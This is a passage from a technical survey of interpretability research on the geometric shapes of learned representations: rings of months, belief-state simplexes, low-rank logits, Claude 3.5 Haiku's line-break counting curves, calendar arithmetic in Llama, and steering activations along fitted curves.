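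The simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but when M is computed from Wikipedia text, about half of them are negative. Karkada and colleagues extended the proof to cover this case. Fitting the exponential to M itself then usually gives the wrong overall size for the ring, but the correct relative sizes for the waves.

### Years, places and the night sky

Historical years also have translation symmetry, but they don't wrap around from 2020 to 1700 as months do from December to January. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles across the period. At σ = 1, the first coordinate follows sin(2.03x), which rises over most of the period. The second follows cos(3.29x), which is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together they trace an open, horseshoe-shaped curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Karkada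 and colleagues found this curve in their Wikipedia embeddings, with kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry partly fails because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.

In a model of the 48 contiguous US states, the co-occurrence of state names is an exponential function of the distance between the states' centres. The function's two constants were chosen by eye, and the eigenvectors had to be computed numerically because the states are unevenly spaced. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and so do the leading components of the word embeddings. The states' embeddings therefore lie on a curved sheet that preserves their geographic arrangement.

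Slow waves also explain why a linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of coordinates, can recover a year or a latitude from these vectors. A sum of sine waves can approximate any steady rise, more accurately with each added wave. With r directions, the bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map.

Storan and colleagues proved a general version for other symmetries. On a sphere, spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines, and they come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. An earlier study reported that language models represent stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found the predicted groups, in order, in five of the seven models. Word embeddings they built from only four astronomy books also placed the objects near their true positions in the sky, with a median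 cosine of 0.68.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The circle of months does not come only from how often months appear with each other. Karkada and colleagues set every month-with-month entry of M to 0, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted values. The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only those matrix entries and left the months' co-occurrences with other words intact.

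Those other words are what preserves the circle. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year t, which affects many words at once. Each word i has a seasonal centre t_i, and its probability rises when t is close to it:

P(i | t) = P_i · [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is given, averaging over the year gives

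P_ij = P_i P_j · [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K measures how much the two bumps overlap. Translation symmetry is then no longer an assumption, since it follows from the shared season.

The model also explains why the circle survives when the month pairs are deleted. With N seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. The deletion alters 144 entries of M however large N is, and no entry of M exceeds 2 in absolute value, so no eigenvalue can move by more than 24. In a large enough vocabulary, the leading eigenvectors therefore barely change.

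The circle depends on the limited number of coordinates. In the idealised case, vectors with as many coordinates as there are words could reproduce every entry of M, including the zeros, and the circle would vanish. Shorter vectors can reproduce the broad seasonal pattern but not the exception.

Karkada and colleagues then tested how many other words are needed to restore the order of the months when all month pairs are deleted. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. These results are the clearest evidence in the paper that statistics cause the shape, because only the word counts changed, not the method.

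### Do language models have the predicted shapes?

The proofs cover only word embeddings. A transformer has a different objective and many layers of attention, so its activations could in principle have looked quite different. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives one theoretical reason to expect a resemblance. It argues that concepts also emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics under next-token prediction.

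Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose vectors have 2,304 coordinates. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations at the last token.

| Concept | Prediction | Word embeddings | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Circle with smaller, faster waves | Circle, with "May" out of place | Circle, with "May" in place |
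| Years, 1700–2020 | Open, rippled curve | The same, with kinks at the world wars | Similar curve, but years with the same last digits are also alike |
| US states | Slow variation across the map | Closest match | Similar, after removing one component |

The departures in Gemma show that tokenisation adds structure unrelated to time or geography. The model splits a year into separate digits, so 1735 and 1835 end in the same tokens and have similar activations. Its largest component for the states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out.

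*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found similar results in another model, Llama 2 7B, with a larger sample of 17,381 places in the United States and 29,503 songs, films and books. Modell looked for functions of location or release date that a linear probe could predict from the model's activations. Three functions of location were much easier to predict than the rest, as expected if slow variation dominates. But after rotating a larger set of functions, he also found many that picked out single states, and some functions of release date that picked out single decades. Distance alone does not obviously explain these boundaries, but they might come from the text, since people write about state borders and decades.

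For language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain Gemma on text with altered co-occurrences, so they did not isolate the cause as they had for word embeddings. The match does count against the explanation that the shapes require a transformer or a task such as calendar arithmetic, because word embeddings show the same shapes without either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base 10, even though it represents them on a circle.

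### What distance along the curve means

A ring in the right order does not guarantee that distances on it mean anything. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when they do. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. Each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value. They then assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d². The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so

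squared distance between vectors = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

A small step in the concept therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long on the curve. Adding up these steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even where the curve bends back and straight-line distance is not proportional.

This can be tested by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest path between points through the links. In an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors, the path length between dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, across all 365 dates. The evidence was weaker for colours, which were compared by hue.

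For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the points lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced the year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation reached 0.99. They chose this scale after plain calendar years had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than the 0.99 suggests. The uneven spacing still conflicts with exact translation symmetry in calendar years, under which any two years a decade apart would be equally distant. Co-occurrences in GPT-2's training text may be stretched in the same way, which would reconcile the symmetry explanation with the spacing, but Karkada and colleagues measured only Wikipedia.

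The two accounts also don't match mathematically. The exponential has a sharp peak at zero, so it is not a smooth function of d². It makes the squared distance between nearby vectors grow in proportion to the interval, but Modell and colleagues' account requires it to grow with the interval squared. As the spacing became finer, the length of the curve would grow without limit. Doubling the radius around a point would take in four times as many neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour estimators would give a timeline a dimension of 2.

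This roughness comes from the fast waves, and keeping only the first few principal components removes it. Modell and colleagues found that their text embeddings fitted simple distances only after such a projection. They attribute this to the remaining components holding other aspects of meaning, and both explanations could be true.

The curve between the points is less certain than the points. Co-occurrence statistics place the seven days of the week on a ring, but they don't determine what lies between neighbouring days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the space between days, for instance to represent the time of day. Adding a clock time to a prompt moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about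 as far.

They also pushed an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. In natural text, too, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. The ring for days of the week is therefore best understood as seven points arranged in a circle.

### Parallelograms from yes-or-no attributes

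Many concepts have no continuous scale. A word is singular or plural, and a monarch is a king or a queen. Word embeddings represent such differences as parallel lines, so the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this from the same matrix. In their model, each word i has d attributes α_ik, each equal to +1 or −1, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add. If both values of every attribute are equally common, the pointwise mutual information is

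ln(P_ij / P_i P_j) = δ + Σ_k γ_k α_ik α_jk

where δ is a constant and γ_k is the strength of attribute k. This matrix has one eigenvector per attribute, plus a constant one, so each word's k-th coordinate is proportional to α_ik. If the attributes are "royal" and "male", king is (1, 1), man is (−1, 1) and woman is (−1, −1). King minus man plus woman is then (1, −1), which is queen.

The result is also low-dimensional, since with d attributes the vectors need only about d directions, but unlike the ring of months, it has no series of waves of increasing frequency.

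The parallelograms are as robust as the circle. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences of the word pairs that make up an analogy, such as king with queen, from a matrix based on Wikipedia. Accuracy on a standard set of 19,544 analogies hardly fell, again because the deleted entries are few, while the attribute that distinguishes the paired words affects the whole vocabulary. In simulations, analogies also survived the random removal of 85% of the words.

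The same word vectors can contain both circles and parallelograms. Karkada and colleagues combined the two models by giving each word both a season and a set of attributes. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their contributions to the logarithm of co-occurrence add, and each has its own directions in the vector space, at right angles to the other's.

### Hierarchies and context

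Neither model accounts for hierarchies, in which "dog" falls under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". Kiho Park and colleagues have found regular geometry for such concepts in language models, and the Korchinski and Karkada papers both list this geometry as unexplained. Independent attributes fit a hierarchy poorly because only a dog can be a poodle or a terrier.

Words with several meanings cause a different problem. "May" is both a month and a verb, and a word embedding combines the two meanings in a single vector that lies off the circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word alone, its activation was also out of place in every layer. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the error shrank from layer to layer and "May" moved into its place between April and June. A table of word pairs has only one row for "May", so it cannot explain this correction. The model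 must have used the earlier words to work out which meaning was intended, and training to predict the next token rewards that kind of inference.

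## What does next-token prediction add beyond word co-occurrence?

Co-occurrence counts ignore order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but different text is likely to follow. A model that predicts the next token has to track such differences, but it needs separate representations for two pasts only if some future text is more likely after one than after the other. Otherwise, it can merge them without predicting any worse. When text comes from a known random process, this rule determines which pasts to merge and how the rest relate to each other.

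### A belief after two tokens

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. The probabilities depend only on the current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three states. S0 always emits 0 and moves to S1, S1 always emits 1 and moves to SR, and SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves to S0.

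An observer sees only the tokens. The best summary of them is the belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Write it as a row of probabilities η, and let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability that state i emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, the new belief is

η′ = η T^(x) / (sum of the entries of η T^(x))

Suppose the observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order S0, S1, SR, and the first token is 1. The process cannot have been in S0, which never emits 1. From S1 it would always emit 1 and move to SR, which contributes 1/3 to SR. From SR it would emit 1 half the time and move to S0, which contributes 1/6 to S0. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second token is 0, S0 contributes 1/3 to S1 and SR contributes 1/3 to S0, and dividing by the total of 2/3 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).

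Three probabilities must sum to 1, so any two of them determine the third, and every belief is a point in a triangle, which is a two-dimensional simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state.

| Tokens seen | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Place in the triangle | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Centre | 1/2 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | On the edge from S0 to SR, two-thirds of the way to SR | 2/3 |
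| 1, then 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Midpoint of the edge from S0 to S1 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | (0, 0, 1) | SR corner | 1/2 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens and give the same prediction for the next token. But if that token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that merged these two beliefs would make errors one step later.

### The triangle in the residual stream

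Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs about the hidden state to a smaller, distorted copy within the triangle, so the beliefs form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64-dimensional activations after the last layer and fitted a linear regression from these to the correct beliefs. The regression found a plane on which the activations reproduced the fractal, and it worked about as well on held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs across inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

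Mess3 is an easy case because each belief gives a different next-token distribution, so even a model that kept only what it needs to predict the next token would have to distinguish them. A harder test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. In this process, many different beliefs give the same next-token prediction. No single layer contained the full geometry, but a regression on all the layers together recovered it. This fits how a transformer works, since attention gives later positions access to a position's earlier layers, while its final layer is used only to predict the next token.

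Prediction does not require this geometry to be linear. Shai and colleagues note that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. They did not test whether their own trained models use the geometry.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports such a test on a simpler task. The models read shuffled triplets containing a cause and two effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. By Bayes' rule, each observed effect should shift the log-odds of the cause up or down by ln(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.8, one effect makes a cause 80% likely, and two agreeing effects make it 94% likely. The models, with only 4,051 parameters, formed a coordinate after attention representing their belief about the cause. Altering this coordinate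 changed their predictions as Bayes' rule implies.

### Storing several beliefs separately

A belief over n hidden states needs n − 1 dimensions. Beliefs about the hidden states behind natural language would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models compress them by splitting the world into parts.

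Suppose text depends on N binary variables. Representing their joint distribution takes 2^N − 1 dimensions, because there are 2^N combinations and their probabilities sum to 1. If the variables are independent, N dimensions are enough, one for each variable's probability. With ten variables, that is 10 dimensions instead of 1,023. More generally, if factor n needs d_n numbers before normalisation, the joint representation takes (Π d_n) − 1 dimensions and the factored one takes Σ (d_n − 1).

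To test which representation transformers learn, the researchers ran five processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and combined their outputs at each step into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. The token labels give no indication of the five parts. A joint representation of all five processes would need 242 dimensions, while a factored one, which represents each process separately, would need 10. Before training, about 100 directions were needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the end of training, 11 were enough, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main model's activations had only 120 coordinates, too few for the joint representation, but lack of room does not explain the factoring, because models with 480 coordinates gave similar results.

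Factoring loses no information if the variables are conditionally independent given the tokens, meaning that an observer who already knows the tokens can't learn more about one variable from the others. The variables can still influence each other through what they emit. Transformers also factored a chain of five processes in which each depended on the outputs of those before it.

When conditional independence fails, factoring makes predictions worse. For example, suppose two binary variables are always equal, and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor that stores only a probability of 1/2 for each variable treats all four combinations as equally likely, although only two can occur. Its loss on a token that reveals both variables is then 2 bits instead of 1.

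Shai and colleagues created this conflict by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so it has to discount a suspicious token's evidence about all five processes at once, which makes its beliefs about them correlated. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to ten at ε = 0.2, but with more noise they later spread into more dimensions, and the models recovered the predictive information that factoring had discarded.

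They interpret the early collapse as a built-in preference for factoring. But correlations between factors may instead be weaker patterns that take longer to learn, since the simplified word2vec model also learned its strongest directions first. Factoring does not require attention, because recurrent networks, which update one hidden vector token by token, also factored, though less cleanly at larger widths.

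### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a process with a visible position instead of a hidden state. A walker takes 20 steps on a square grid and must finish at a fixed point, with every valid route equally likely. The walker's position and the number of steps remaining are a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the past doesn't help predict its future. After seven moves, there are 16,384 possible sequences but only 64 possible positions.

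The trained transformers computed this statistic in their first attention block, in the form (x/t, y/t, log t), where (x, y) is the position after t moves. The attention head gave roughly equal weight to all the moves so far, and opposite moves contributed opposite vectors, so the head roughly averaged the moves. After right, right, up and left, the average move is (1/4, 1/4), which is the displacement (1, 1) divided by 4. A linear fit from x/t, y/t and log t explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations just after attention.

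Networks trained with one endpoint and with two had almost the same geometry at this stage, even though the correct predictions differed between the two tasks. The MLP then reshaped that geometry to suit each task.

In a version with obstacles, the walker has the same options for its next move at three different positions, but the moves possible after that differ. The activations still separated the three positions. In the one-layer transformers, the models can't have kept this information for use in later predictions, because later positions have access only to the original embeddings of earlier tokens, not to the activations that attention has produced. The extra information is better explained as a by-product of averaging, which is easy for attention to compute.

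The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same loss. Their activations contained the same coordinates but mixed with a lot of other variation. The data and the objective determined what information a good predictor needed, and the architecture affected how prominently that information appeared.

### A ring planted in ordinary text

All these processes are far simpler than language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) came closer by adding a known hidden variable to text written by Gemma 2 2B. He took eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. At every token he added one of the eight to Gemma's activations, which subtly changed its choice of words. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one stayed the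 same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average.

Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other state with equal probability, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the tracking did not depend on knowledge of the ring. The two models did not differ before the first change of state, when knowing which states are neighbours does not help.

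Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states themselves form a ring. He averaged the activations for each state, and in the first analysis the averages lay in ring order. But activations may still reflect the previous state for a while after a switch, and the previous state is always a neighbour, so this blending alone could produce a ring. He therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens before the first switch. The ring disappeared from the top two principal components, but a circle fitted with the states in the correct order still explained 38% of the variance between the averages at layer 11.

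The baseline for that figure is about 29%, which is what averages with no structure would give, because eight centred points have up to seven independent directions of variation and the circle uses two. The stronger evidence is that the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control models it ranked near the middle. The main control differed only in how the variable moved, so the result links the ring to the variable's dynamics.

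Word co-occurrence could also explain the ring, so the planted-text experiment does not show that the ring requires next-token prediction. Neighbouring states follow each other in the text, which makes the words they favour appear near each other more often. This pattern could produce a ring in the same way as it does for the months of the year. Training word embeddings on the planted text would help to separate the two explanations.

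### Searching Gemma for simplexes

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for simplexes that had formed in ordinary pretraining, using text in which nobody had planted a variable. He grouped the 16,384 directions of a layer-20 sparse autoencoder into clusters whose directions share a low-dimensional subspace, fitted a simplex to each cluster's activity, and selected 13 candidates.

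A group of directions can fill a triangle without representing a mixture of its corners, for instance if each direction is active in a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single direction in the cluster. Five of the 13 candidate clusters passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled clusters did. Position could predict better simply because it combines many directions, even if the cluster doesn't represent a belief, so he also pushed activations towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched those corners.

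Only one cluster did well on both tests. Its three corners appear to correspond to grammatical person ("he" or "they", "I", and "you"). Its steering score was 0.419, compared with 0.358 for the best random cluster. The judge could not reliably recognise the "you" corner even in unaltered text. The predictive advantage also held near the corners but not in the interior, where a belief divided between states should lie. The evidence supports a distinction between first and third person more than it supports a full triangle of beliefs.

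### Low rank in a model's predictions

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low-dimensional structure in logits rather than activations. They built a matrix with one row for each prompt h and one column for each pair of a continuation f and a token z. Each entry is the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the continuations include every text up to some length, a row contains everything needed to generate text of that length from its prompt.

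The matrices covered about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, mostly from Wikipedia, with the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. Golowich and colleagues measured the matrices' approximate rank in two ways.

The first used singular values, which give the size of each successive rank-1 component of a matrix. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most models and 0.536 for OLMo 7B. When α is above 1/2, the rank needed for any chosen relative accuracy stays bounded as the matrix grows, whereas below 1/2 it grows with the matrix. An untrained OLMo 1B had an α of about 0.374, so training produced the structure.

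The second replaced each matrix with approximations of rank 5 to 500 and turned the approximate logits back into probabilities. The average KL divergence, which measures how far these probabilities were from the model's own, fell as a power of the rank. The curve hardly changed for submatrices with up to 16 times fewer entries.

Calling the logits "low rank" is still generous. In a follow-up study of OLMo 2 1B, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the average error in the logits fell only as about rank^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank.

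The approximation is good enough to generate text for a target prompt without giving the model that prompt during generation. If the matrix has low rank, the row for one prompt is close to a weighted sum of other rows. Golowich and colleagues found the weights by regression, using 40,000 other prompts. To generate each new token, they appended the text generated so far to every one of those prompts, ran OLMo 1B on each, took the weighted sum of the logits, and sampled from the result.

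This worked even when the other prompts were nonsense, made by shuffling tokens among them. When the target prompt was the start of an article about a radio station in Oklahoma, one continuation mentioned broadcasting to Tulsa. Across 15 tokens, the method's predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier checkpoint, or of the same model shown only the last five tokens. The method needed the target prompt beforehand, because the regression used the model's logits for that prompt followed by various continuations.

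### From predictions back to activations

This structure does not follow from the limit that the output matrix places on single-token logits. Even if all the single-token logit vectors were multiples of one vector, the multiple could vary arbitrarily with the combination of prompt and continuation, so the larger matrix could still have very high rank.

Belief states imply low rank in a matrix of probabilities. In a hidden Markov process, the probability of continuation f after prompt h is the dot product of the belief after h with a vector that depends only on f. The matrix of these probabilities therefore has a rank no higher than the number of hidden states. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses a general form of this connection, in which the rank of a similar matrix equals the number of states in an equivalent weighted automaton. Logits involve logarithms of probabilities,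 and taking logarithms can change the rank, so the rank of a logit matrix does not measure the number of hidden states.

Golowich and colleagues proved that a model's logit matrices have rank at most d if and only if some model with a d-dimensional state could produce the same text distribution. That second model updates its state with a linear map for each token and computes the logits as a linear function of the state. A rank of at most d therefore implies that a d-dimensional summary of the prompt exists, but not that the transformer stores it in one activation. The relevant information may be spread over many positions and layers, since attention can access any earlier token. Activations can also vary in directions that never affect the output.

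Low-dimensional activations do not guarantee a low-rank logit matrix either. Suppose a model stores each prompt as an angle θ on a circle, and the logit of some token after the k-th of 100 continuations is cos(kθ). The activations have intrinsic dimension 1, but the logit matrix has rank at least 100.

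## Do models need these shapes in order to compute?

Training may preserve a curve in one layer's activations because later layers use it. For example, the months may stay on a circle because a circle makes some later calculation easy. Finding the circle does not establish this, because a probe can recover information that the model never uses. To test the explanation, researchers would need to change only the position on the curve and check whether the output changes as it would if the model were doing the proposed calculation.

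### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often break lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word, but its input does not include the number of characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

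Averaging the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 gives 150 averages that lie along a twisting curve. Six directions account for 95% of their variance. Although the curve is far from straight, a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985.

Two interventions showed that the model uses this curve. When the researchers removed its subspace from an early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another count. Doing this in just the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

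Attention heads compare the count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. In the residual stream, the vectors for equal counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The query and key matrices of one "boundary head" rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer does not align the curves this way.

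One boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the outputs of several heads with different offsets add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the counts. In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

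Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the line length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects, and strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

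### What the extra dimensions are for

If the count x and the width y each lay on a straight line through the origin, their dot product would be proportional to xy. It would grow with both numbers and have no peak where they match. A curve made of waves, like the ring of months, avoids this. Measure positions as angles on a closed loop, and let

v(x) = (a₁ cos x, a₁ sin x, a₂ cos 2x, a₂ sin 2x, …)

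Rotating the first pair of coordinates by δ, the second by 2δ and so on turns v(x) into v(x + δ). The dot product of this rotated vector with v(y) is

Σ_n a_n² cos(n(x + δ − y))

which is largest when y = x + δ. A single linear map can therefore detect a chosen gap at any position. With only the first pair of coordinates, the peak is broad. The faster waves, which form the ripples, make it narrower but take up more dimensions.

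Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ripples are the best compromise between dimension and resolution. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the others, but for 150 counts this could take 150 dimensions. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors of the ideal similarity matrix gives the closest approximation in fewer dimensions. Similarity then falls below zero as the distance between counts grows, and rises again farther out. They found the same pattern in Haiku. The real curve is not a perfect set of waves, partly because its resolution is lower for large counts, but waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

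The model also has to build the curve. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. Over the next few layers, the representation becomes more sharply peaked around each count, as we would expect if the model needed to tell neighbouring counts apart.

### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

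A circle seems ideal for calendar questions, since adding six months could mean turning halfway round it. Small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, do use circles this way.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circles representing days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They counted a two-dimensional feature as genuine only if no rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle meets this test because one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values. They ran interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation for calendar arithmetic.

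*Arithmetic in the Wild* traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The MLP in layer 18 does the addition at the last token. The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout, but a circle for the answer does not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

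The researchers tested this by copying the part of the activation that holds the answer from one prompt to another:

- When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.
- When they copied it from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February.
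- Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both lead to September. On a twelve-month circle, they would be the same point.

The model can even compute the correct sum but answer with the wrong month. When it answered a month question incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying the activation into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

The addition itself does use circles, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons lowered it only to 86%.

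The two studies may not conflict. Moving the representation of "August" around its circle would change the answer whether the model calculates by rotating the circle or only uses the position to look up the number 8. An intervention can therefore show that a circle carries information without showing that the model calculates by moving around it. The base-10 result comes from one model and covers only questions that count forwards.

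### Steering along the curve

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence its output, usually by adding a fixed vector. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer to questions about days, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

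Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the intermediate values in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between values that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated tokens. The table shows how far the outputs were from those the model produces without steering.

| Task | Deviation, straight path | Deviation, curved path |
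|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to lie on the curve. For days, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

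Other work suggests the same thing. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering along a fitted curve kept predictions closer to the target distribution than steering in a straight line. Modell changed the release years that Llama 2 7B gave for songs, films and books by adding vectors that trace the model's curve for time.

These results show that position on the curve affects the output, and that later layers handle points on the curve better than points far from it. They do not show that the model computes by moving along the curve. In the calendar tasks, the addition happens in layer 18, so steering at layer 28 changes an answer the model has already computed.

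Curved features may also be a small part of what models represent. Mackey and colleagues separated the straight and curved parts of activations using the tangent space, the set of directions in which an activation can move while staying on the manifold. An activation that varies along a ray from the origin lies in its tangent space, whereas one on a circle around the origin is perpendicular to its tangent space. In a small network that did modular addition and also reconstructed a list of numbers, keeping only the tangent part reduced addition accuracy to chance but preserved the reconstruction. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the tangent part held most of the content the researchers could interpret, except in some tasks with known curved structure.

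### Basins around natural activations

Models often still write coherent text after crude steering, which suggests that later layers correct some of the disturbance. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for this correction in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They drew a circle around the origin through a natural activation, passed every point on it through one or more layers, and measured how the layers stretched or compressed it.

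The comparison used synthetic activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, so effective rank and every other measure based on covariance are the same for both sets. But natural activations generally grew longer as they passed through a layer, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the layer where growth best separated the two sets in each model, a natural activation grew more than a synthetic one between 96.5% and 99.7% of the time.

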